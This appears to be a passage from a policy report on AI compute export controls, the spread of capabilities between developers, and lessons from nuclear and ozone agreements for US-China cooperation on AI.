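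The United States can also do much of this alone. It claims authority over foreign-made chips that rely on American technology, wherever they are sold. That brings the suppliers' governments close to being what Olson called a privileged group, in which at least one member gains enough from a shared good to provide it alone. But it also means the controls change with American priorities.

### How suppliers could set conditions

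Export licences are the most direct method. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes treating advanced chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would apply for a licence that identified the chips, the recipient and any planned transfers. Inspectors would visit data centres to check the chips against the declared inventory, and tamper-evident cameras would monitor them between visits. Owners would have to prove they had destroyed worn-out chips, so that nobody could secretly resell them.

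Customer checks extend this control to rented chips. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Sellers and data-centre operators have to find out who ultimately owns their customers.

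The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each calculation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. At 40 percent of their rated 16-bit speed, they would perform about 2.6 × 10^24 operations in 100 days, a little under half of what Moonshot used to train Kimi K2.5. Data centres that work as one system count together, but a developer might still rent smaller amounts from several unconnected operators.

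Chips could also report where they are. A computer at a known location sends a chip a signal and times the reply. Since nothing travels faster than light, a chip that replies within a millisecond must be within 150 kilometres. A smuggler can delay the reply to make a chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer. Hendrycks and colleagues think this would usually be enough to tell which country a chip is in. They also suggest chips that need regular permission to keep working, or that connect only to approved chips and so can't form a large unauthorised cluster. They expect these features to reduce smuggling but not end it.

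The same tools could enforce a common rule. A government could license chips only to data centres that refuse to host training runs above an agreed limit, or only to developers that admit safety evaluators. Current American controls mostly restrict who gets chips and for what purpose. They don't require American developers to slow down or test anything, or offer Chinese developers more chips for doing so.

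### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

In May 1974, India tested a nuclear explosive made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Seven states that sold nuclear technology (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan) began meeting in London the following year to agree on conditions for their exports. The group had 15 members when it published its guidelines in 1978 and now has 48, including China, which joined in 2004.

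Outsiders could buy the listed equipment only if they let international inspectors check how they used it. In 1992, after inspectors discovered how much Iraq's secret weapons programme had bought abroad, the group tightened its terms. Most buyers now had to open all their nuclear facilities to inspection, and a new list covered goods with both nuclear and non-nuclear uses. In 2008, the members made an exception that let India buy nuclear technology while keeping its weapons.

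The worst leak began with knowledge, when Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had worked on uranium centrifuges for a Dutch contractor, took designs home in 1975. Pakistan then bought many of the parts from European companies. From the late 1980s, Khan's network sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya, using front companies in Dubai and eventually a factory in Malaysia, a country outside the group. The network operated for well over a decade before the authorities stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya in October 2003.

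Even so, since the group began, only Pakistan and North Korea have joined the states that have openly tested nuclear weapons. Export controls contributed to this, but so did treaties, alliances and threats. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that limiting the spread took great effort, including decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and that the limits were enforceable only because weapons depend on enriched uranium.

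### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy the ozone layer. In the 1980s a few chemical companies made them, and DuPont had about a quarter of the world market. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Economic Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited CFC production and consumption. It would take effect once 11 states with at least two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so no small country could delay it.

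The Montreal Protocol put countries that stayed out at a disadvantage. Members stopped buying CFCs from them and later stopped selling CFCs to them. The protocol also made joining easier for developing countries by giving them ten extra years to comply. In 1990, the members created a fund to help pay for these countries' transition, with $160 million for the first three years and up to $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. By 2009, every member of the United Nations had ratified the protocol.

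People evaded the CFC phase-out too. In the 1990s, smugglers sold CFCs in rich countries that had already phased them out. In 2018, scientists reported that annual emissions of CFC-11 had risen by about 13,000 tonnes since 2012, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions soon fell again. Anyone could detect this cheating by measuring the air, but a secret training run can't be detected that way.

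The protocol's combination of penalties and rewards is the part most worth copying. The November rule has roughly similar penalties, since the US government says it may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, or downgrade their export status. But it offers no reward comparable to the protocol's fund. A complete embargo on China would reduce US bargaining power, because a supplier can attach conditions only to chips it is willing to sell. It would also give Chinese companies more reason to build their own supply chain.

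The chemical companies also had substitutes to sell, often at higher prices, whereas Nvidia has no safer product that would make up for selling fewer chips.

### What AI changes

Anyone with a model's weights can copy them at almost no cost and needs chips only to run the model, whereas every bomb needs its own uranium and every old refrigerator needed its own CFCs. At 4 bits per parameter, Kimi K3 would fit on two servers with eight Nvidia B200 chips each. A system designed to find clusters of hundreds or thousands of chips would not detect those two servers.

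Better algorithms also shrink the training clusters that inspectors would have to find. On the same assumptions as before, Kimi K2.5's final training run would have needed about 1,700 H100s for 100 days. If the compute needed falls tenfold a year, the same result would take about 170 H100s a year later. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking until inspectors had to worry about anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

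### How well have the controls held?

American policy on selling chips to China has changed direction several times.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The US restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China |
| October 2023 | It tightens the limits and extends their scope |
| January 2025 | The Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a licensing system for the whole world |
| April 2025 | The Trump administration requires licences for the H20, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with earlier limits |
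| May 2025 | It announces that it won't enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
| July 2025 | It lifts the H20 restriction, after which China limits imports of the chip |
| December 2025 | It announces plans to approve sales of the more powerful H200 |
| November 2026 | It restricts rented compute and formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule |

Each change affected large numbers of chips. Before the April 2025 restriction, China had legally imported H20s with the computing power of about 220,000 H100s, more than Epoch AI thinks smugglers brought in during all of 2024. McGuire argued against the December decision in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, on the grounds that Huawei can't catch up with Nvidia. But Nvidia's chief executive told the Senate Banking Committee, in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), that the United States is best served when the world's AI runs on American technology.

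By Epoch AI's central estimates, chip smuggling roughly tripled from the equivalent of about 159,000 H100s in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. Two alleged schemes account for almost 90% of the publicly reported diversion. In one, US prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, of which Nvidia could locate about 86,000. These figures don't show how many chips reached China, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting any.

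Trade statistics also suggest smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Huang acknowledged on 3 December 2026 that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. The November rule now requires licences for shipments to five countries with a high risk of diversion (Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil), but exempts American companies operating there if they file the required reports.

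Rented capacity could be even larger, and Chinese companies could generally use it legally until November. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts it between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents, a wide range because cloud companies don't publish the figure. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives two estimates of all the compute available to China, including smuggled and rented chips. Counting chips gives 2.7 million H100-equivalents, and counting the work Chinese companies need chips for gives 2.8 million. If these are right, the upper end of the range for rented chips is far too high.

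Stricter enforcement would buy less time than these quantities suggest. Suppose that a Chinese developer lost a third of its compute, about the share of China's total that smugglers had supplied by the end of 2025, while the leaders' effective compute kept growing 50-fold a year. The developer's lag would grow by

ln(1.5) / ln(50) ≈ 0.10 years,

or a little over a month. If software improves only twofold a year, the leaders' effective compute grows tenfold and the added lag is about two months. Losing half its compute would add two to four months. This rough calculation leaves out the chips a developer needs to serve customers, and a sudden loss could disrupt its work for longer.

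### Should control stop the spread or buy time?

Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep AI that could help cause a catastrophe away from terrorists and other rogue actors indefinitely. They would control chips, protect model weights and sensitive research from theft, and build safeguards into the models. They argue compute largely determines what a model can do, so limiting a group's chips limits the harm it can cause. They also expect China to see the advantage of guarding its own chips, just as Russia and the United States gained from securing nuclear material after the Soviet Union collapsed.

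Toner agrees that such attacks are a serious danger but thinks that permanent nonproliferation would become steadily more intrusive and less effective. She proposes relying instead on an *adaptation buffer*, the time between a dangerous capability first appearing in a leading model and becoming widely available. She thinks governments and companies should use that time to repair critical software, screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and prepare vaccines. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) likewise argues that controlling diffusion becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows.

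Toner's objection is narrow. She thinks export controls are useless against someone with eight chips in a basement but could realistically limit how many developers can build the largest clusters. She also thinks chips with built-in controls are a promising way to verify an agreement between the United States and China. Her argument covers misuse by people, not the danger of AI systems escaping control, and she is much less confident that society could adapt to that danger.

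If nonproliferation works, dangerous capabilities should stay with a few developers for years. Toner instead expects them to spread within months or a few years whatever governments do about chips, and expects the damage to depend on how well defenders have prepared. Events in cybersecurity have so far fitted her prediction better. The open model GLM-5.3 was comparable to Claude Mythos Preview at building complete attacks within five months of Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview.

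The episode shows that chip controls alone, with all their gaps, did not keep this capability scarce for even half a year. It isn't a fair test of the whole nonproliferation programme, which nobody has tried in full. No government has stopped companies from publishing model weights, and the November rule even removed the export category that the Biden administration had created for weights.

Recent lags suggest a buffer of about four to seven months for most capabilities. Defenders could have had longer with Mythos Preview, since Anthropic's employees were already using a version of it in February. A few months is enough to fix many software flaws, but not to replace old equipment in hospitals and power stations. Even the first Covid-19 vaccine, which was developed exceptionally fast, wasn't authorised in the US until 11 months after the virus's genome was published. Preparation for biological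 threats would therefore have to start before a model has the capability, so Toner wants better forecasts of what the next models will be able to do.

She also supports limited delays. If Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai each waited six months before publishing the weights of a new model, defenders would gain several times as much time as they would if all chip smuggling into China ended.

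## Could the spread of capabilities make cooperation easier?

Diffusion probably makes some kinds of cooperation easier. It gives rival governments a common interest in keeping dangerous models away from terrorists, and it lets outsiders check what developers claim about safety. In theory it could also slow the race between developers, but that depends on new findings reaching every developer at once, and at present they take months to spread.

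### A smaller prize for coming first

Companies race partly because the first to reach a new capability can charge a high price for it. If competitors soon sell something similar for less, being first is worth less. In the racing model by Gan, three laboratories compete for a prize that makes up half of what they stand to gain. If the prize is only a quarter, the share of compute they devote to capability research falls from 50 to about 8 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 49 percent.

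Gan also considers complete diffusion, in which every laboratory publishes each capability finding immediately. The laboratories then share one frontier and reach every milestone together, so working faster no longer improves any laboratory's chance of winning the prize.

Publication also changes how each laboratory weighs the danger. Let V again be the value of a month's delay by every laboratory, N the number of laboratories and r the cost to a laboratory of receiving its payoff a month later. Suppose that one laboratory cuts its research by enough to delay its own progress by a month. If findings are private, it bears the whole cost r, and the world becomes safer by only V / N. Even without a prize, it therefore slows down only if V is at least Nr. If findings are public, the same cut delays everybody by 1/N of a month. The safety gain is still V / N, but the cost to the laboratory is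 now only r / N, so it slows down if

V / N ≥ r / N, or equivalently V ≥ r.

The laboratories would slow down under exactly this condition if they decided together. The table compares three laboratories in each situation. The hurdle is the smallest reduction in danger for which a laboratory will accept another month's delay.

| Situation | Hurdle | Compute spent on capability research | Months | Chance of catastrophe |
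|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing with private findings | 8.3% | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Private findings, no prize for speed | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Immediate publication of all findings | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

The last condition does not depend on N, the number of laboratories, so a tenth or twentieth laboratory would not make the others less willing to slow down. This is because of Olson's free-rider problem, which here helps safety. Publication makes capability research a public good, and developers do less of it because their rivals get the results for free. The AI Futures Project's Plan A relies on the same effect.

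Gan presents this as an ideal case and names several ways in which real publication would fall short:

- A laboratory that publishes late has a head start until it does, which brings back part of the contest.
- Research that a laboratory keeps private gives it a reason to speed up again.
- Published findings also reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out. Publishing only within one country would require some way of keeping foreigners out.

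Private research is probably the most serious of these problems. If every other laboratory publishes everything, one that hides its own findings can use the published work and get ahead. The laboratories would therefore need an agreement to publish, with inspectors to enforce it, and that agreement could fail for the same reasons as an agreement to slow down.

### When openness tightens the race

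The philosopher Nick Bostrom was more worried about openness in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). If developers promptly publish their code, algorithms and insights, they will differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them will be close to the lead.

In a close race, a developer that stops for safety work may lose its lead. Suppose a developer has finished an advanced system but needs six more months to build and test controls for it. If it is nine months ahead, it can do that work and still be first, but if it is only three months ahead, it has to choose between the safety work and the lead. A safety measure that makes the system slower or less capable can force the same choice. Bostrom adds that a larger pool of competitors is harder to coordinate and more likely to include a reckless one.

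Gan and Bostrom reach different conclusions mainly because they make different assumptions about whether one developer can finish first. In Gan's ideal case nobody can, because the finding that completes the work reaches everyone immediately. Bostrom's developers share most of what they know, but one of them can still win, perhaps by adding one final insight to the shared ideas. Openness then shortens the leads but doesn't remove the prize for winning. Bostrom's assumption is closer to the present industry, in which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their best methods to themselves.

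Bostrom thought that openness could encourage cooperation if it worked as a promise to share. Developers who expect to benefit fully from AI even if a rival builds it first have less reason to put speed before safety. But a company can break such a promise just when it begins to matter. OpenAI had made openness part of its brand when Bostrom wrote, but it now keeps its best models closed.

He also suggested giving competitors a stake in one another's success, such as by owning each other's shares or starting joint research ventures. These arrangements would reduce the advantage of winning without giving the technology to anyone else, so they don't depend on diffusion.

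### Does it matter less who gains more?

Governments may refuse an agreement that benefits them if it benefits a rival more. Political scientists call this a concern for *relative gains*. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, argued that this concern is a real obstacle to cooperation between two states but matters much less when more states are involved.

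An invented example shows why. Suppose that country A would gain 4 from a deal with country B, which would gain 6. A judges the deal by its own gain minus 0.8 times the average gain of its rivals. If there are n countries and the others get nothing from the deal, its value to A is

4 − 0.8 × 6 / (n − 1).

With two countries the value is −0.8, so A refuses. With three it is 1.6 and with five it is 2.8, so A accepts. B's larger gain matters less to A because B is now only one of several rivals.

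Refusing can also become harmful to A. If A turns down the deal and B makes it with a third country instead, A gains nothing while its four rivals gain an average of 2.5. By A's own measure, it is then 2 worse off than before.

Joseph Grieco, a political scientist who thinks that relative gains often prevent cooperation, replied in Grieco, Powell and Snidal's exchange *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993). He argued that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist case. Snidal answered with a further proof that the effect of relative gains shrinks as the number of states grows, even without the assumptions Grieco disputed. Robert Powell, whose model Grieco had called constructive but incomplete, defended the use of different assumptions about what states want and what constrains them.

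Snidal himself noted that relative gains may still shape cooperation when a few states matter far more than the rest. AI is such a case. If A in the example directs 90 percent of its concern at B, the value of the deal is −0.32 even with five countries, and A refuses again. The American government's concern is about as concentrated on China. Seth (2026), in *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, reports that US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent called China getting ahead the biggest risk in AI. The number of countries with near-frontier developers has also fallen from three to two since 2023, so the growing number of companies has not diluted this rivalry.

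The argument also works better for some deals than for others, because B's gain matters less in a larger group only when the other countries gain nothing. If A slowed its AI development alone, all its rivals would gain on it at once. With four rivals that each gain 6, the average gain is still 6, and A is no more willing to slow down than it was with one rival. This is why extra competitors increase the pressure to race in Gan's model but reduce the concern for relative gains in Snidal's. More AI powers might therefore make it easier for two of them to exchange testing methods without making any of them more willing to slow down.

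### A common interest in keeping others out

Rivals can also cooperate to stop anyone else from getting what they have. The United States and the Soviet Union did this with nuclear weapons at the height of the Cold War.

In the 1950s, both superpowers abandoned nuclear secrecy and began to share the technology with allies such as France and China, according to research by Jeff Colgan and Nicholas Miller summarised in the Watson Institute's *Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing* (2019). Soon afterwards, the superpowers worked together to create the International Atomic Energy Agency, which placed safeguards on such assistance. France tested a bomb in 1960 and China in 1964. Between those tests, President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s.

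In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of a treaty to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature the following July. It recognised five nuclear-weapon states, all of which had tested before 1967. Every other member promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections, in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the five would negotiate on disarmament.

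The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2015) argue that the superpowers colluded on nonproliferation because they had already seen how proliferation disrupted their alliances. In their theory, widespread nonproliferation requires both superpowers to pressure the states that hold out. The superpowers can manage this only if most other states comply willingly because the treaty offers them something. Coe and Vaynman found support for this in how the superpowers reacted to states that failed to join or comply, and concluded that the treaty had substantially reduced proliferation.

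Historians disagree about why the superpowers cooperated. In a review forum published by ISSF, Leopoldo Nuti gave more weight to Soviet fears of a nuclear-armed West Germany and to the fact that the superpowers had become equally able to destroy each other. If he is right, the spread of nuclear weapons was only part of the reason they cooperated, and the rough balance between them was another.

Whatever the cause, American and Soviet officials cooperated closely. War on the Rocks' *The Good Old Days of the Cold War* describes how they shared sensitive intelligence, worked out rules for nuclear exports and met regularly. They supported each other so often that states without nuclear weapons complained of "superpower collusion". The Quincy Institute pointed out in a January 2026 brief that many agreements to control nuclear weapons came during periods of intense distrust and even active conflict.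 Poor relations between the United States and China therefore don't rule out similar cooperation.

For years, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty restrained other countries far more than the United States and the Soviet Union. The Soviet nuclear stockpile grew about fourfold between 1968 and the mid-1980s. President Johnson announced talks on the two superpowers' own weapons the day the treaty opened for signature, and the treaty may have helped start them. The talks led to limits on missiles and missile defences in 1972, but not to smaller arsenals. A similar AI agreement could keep dangerous models away from other countries while the two leading countries continued to race.

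### Are the United States and China doing the same?

American and Chinese officials have begun to describe a common interest of this kind. During a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol to keep non-state "bad actors" from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). Semafor reported that he called the two countries the "AI superpowers".

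In September, Xi told Trump that they could jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, according to the Chinese account of their talks in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026). Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) reports that Bessent proposed that week that each government notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security. In November, Bessent announced a dialogue in which the two governments would share methods for testing advanced models and create a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

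These steps concern misuse, accidents and testing, and none of them slows either country's developers. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy note in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the September summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Trump had written that morning that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". In ABC News's *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), analysts said that the two countries share the risk but remain competitors.

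It is also unclear whether diffusion led the United States and China to hold talks. Bessent said in May that China was interested in guardrails because the United States was ahead. If so, China would become less interested as it caught up. His explanation supports his own case for keeping the lead, so it isn't strong evidence, but the timing of the talks is another reason to doubt that diffusion was the cause. They took place in Beijing a month after Anthropic revealed what Claude Mythos could do. A sudden advance by a leader may have worried both governments more than the growing number of followers.

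The nuclear comparison is also weak in another way. Bell and colleagues (2023, *The Washington Quarterly*) attribute much of the success of nonproliferation to American power, including leverage over other countries' civilian nuclear programmes. The United States has comparable leverage over AI through chips, but it uses most of it against China, the country whose cooperation it would need. Chinese developers also publish the weights of near-frontier models with their government's permission, whereas neither superpower let its companies give away finished bombs. Before the United States and China could limit the spread of AI together, they would have to agree on which models are too dangerous to release.

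### Countries with models of their own

Countries that have no leading developers may suspect that safety rules are meant to keep them behind. Roytburg reports that Pakistan told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Pakistan is a founding member of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched that July with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. China presents the organization to developing countries as a way to share AI instead of depending on a few American companies.

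A country with capable models of its own has less to fear from such rules. It also has more to offer, because it can test models, report incidents from its laboratories and open its data centres to inspectors. Bostrom adds that openness makes it less likely that a small group will monopolise the benefits of AI. A government that expects to share in those benefits should find it easier to accept limits.

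But a more capable country also has more to give up, and its refusal does more damage. China stayed outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty for more than two decades, then joined in 1992 as a recognised nuclear power. Membership required little of it because it could keep its weapons. India, which first tested a nuclear device in 1974, could have joined only by giving up its weapons, and it has never joined.

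The important factor in these cases was whether the rule let the country keep what it already had. A freeze on frontier AI would preserve the leaders' advantage over a follower six months behind. The follower might demand time to catch up first, and the leaders would have little reason to grant it. A ban on using AI to make biological weapons would be easier to accept, because it would not weaken anyone's competitive position. Amodei proposed to the Security Council that countries begin with small agreements of this sort, then build ways to verify one another's commitments.

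Countries can feel less dependent without having their own frontier developers. An open model that they can run on their own computers gives them some of the same security, even if it is months old. But it gives them little influence over how fast the frontier moves, so it may increase their goodwill more than their bargaining power.

### Checking one another's safety claims

Developers are more likely to keep a safety promise if others can check it. Özcan and colleagues complain that outsiders often can't tell whether companies follow their own safety frameworks, or whether the frameworks work. In 2025, for example, Meta released its most advanced open-weight models without publishing an assessment against its own framework. Because the weights were public, outsiders could at least test the models, whereas they can test a closed model only as far as its developer allows.

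Bostrom gives two reasons why safety research might gain more from outsiders than capability research does. Developers can fool themselves more easily about safety than about capability, because they get clearer feedback on capability. Outsiders may also be more willing to work on safety, which is a public good, because they have less to gain from making a particular company's system stronger.

Open models can help in an emergency too. Hugging Face's chief executive told the Security Council that his team used a Chinese open model during the breach involving OpenAI because safeguards on closed American models had blocked its requests. Defenders often have to ask the same questions as attackers, so safeguards meant to stop attackers may also block defenders.

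However, openness also helps capability research, and Bostrom thought it might help capability research more than safety research. Safety researchers already publish much of their work, so general openness adds less to what they know. Openness could also lead developers to build on the same code and designs, so one hidden flaw could appear in many systems. Outsiders would be more likely to find the flaw, but nobody could make everyone who had downloaded the model install the fix.

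Developers can get much of this benefit without releasing anything dangerous. Bostrom considered openness about safety methods clearly good as long as it didn't reveal too much else. Researchers can try most of these methods on models that are no longer the most capable. If a method works on a six-month-old open model, a leading laboratory can test it on its newest one.

### What can a crowd months behind achieve?

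The best open models have recently trailed the frontier by a few months, so findings spread much faster than in a closed field but much more slowly than in Gan's ideal case. The table sorts the arguments by what they would help and whether they apply to such partial diffusion.

| Effect of diffusion | Slowing the race | Sharing safety work | Restricting dangerous capabilities | Does it work with followers months behind? |
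|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller prize for coming first | Yes, if findings spread at once | Little effect | Makes it harder | Only partly |
| Less concern for relative gains | Little effect | Helps deals between a few countries | Little effect | No, it needs more countries at the frontier |
| Common interest against newcomers | Not so far | Helps with testing and warnings | Helps | Yes, while the leaders stay ahead |
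| More countries with their own models | Uncertain | Helps | Could help or hinder | Partly, through open models |
| Outside testing | Little effect | Helps | Each release makes it harder | Yes |

Partial diffusion helps least with the race itself. By Gan's formula, a laboratory that is 12 months ahead of two level rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning the prize, compared with 40 percent for a four-month lead and 33 percent when all three are level. If every finding leaked after four months, no laboratory could build a 12-month lead. But level laboratories compete for the first month of a lead, and a leak in the fourth month would not make that first month less valuable, so the leaders would still face a hurdle of 8.3 percent.

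Followers can still reduce the leaders' incentive to race by taking customers, which shrinks the prize. But they may also make each month of exclusive sales more valuable. In Gan's formula, if the prize's share halved and the advantage of each month's head start doubled, the laboratories would race exactly as hard as before. Bostrom likewise notes that copying takes time, so even a brief period of exclusivity can make an idea profitable.

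So far there is little sign that a smaller prize for leading has slowed any developer down. The number of near-frontier developers has roughly doubled since 2023, while the leaders have kept increasing their spending on compute several-fold a year. They might have spent even more with fewer followers, or they may expect the prize to keep growing despite the competition.

The benefits of diffusion also can't just be added together, because they depend on different amounts of diffusion. For example, publication removes the contest only if nobody is ahead, but leaders must be ahead of newcomers to cooperate in keeping them out. An equal race between two countries could also make a pause harder to enforce. In Gan's model, a follower with as much compute as the leader could catch up so quickly that deterring it from cheating would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example.

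Moving from today's lag to immediate publication could also be dangerous. If the lag shrank gradually from four months to one, each leader would have less time to stop for safety work but would still benefit from winning. Requiring every laboratory to start publishing everything on the same date would avoid that stage, but it would also give any dangerous finding to the terrorists and other newcomers that the leaders have a common interest in keeping out.
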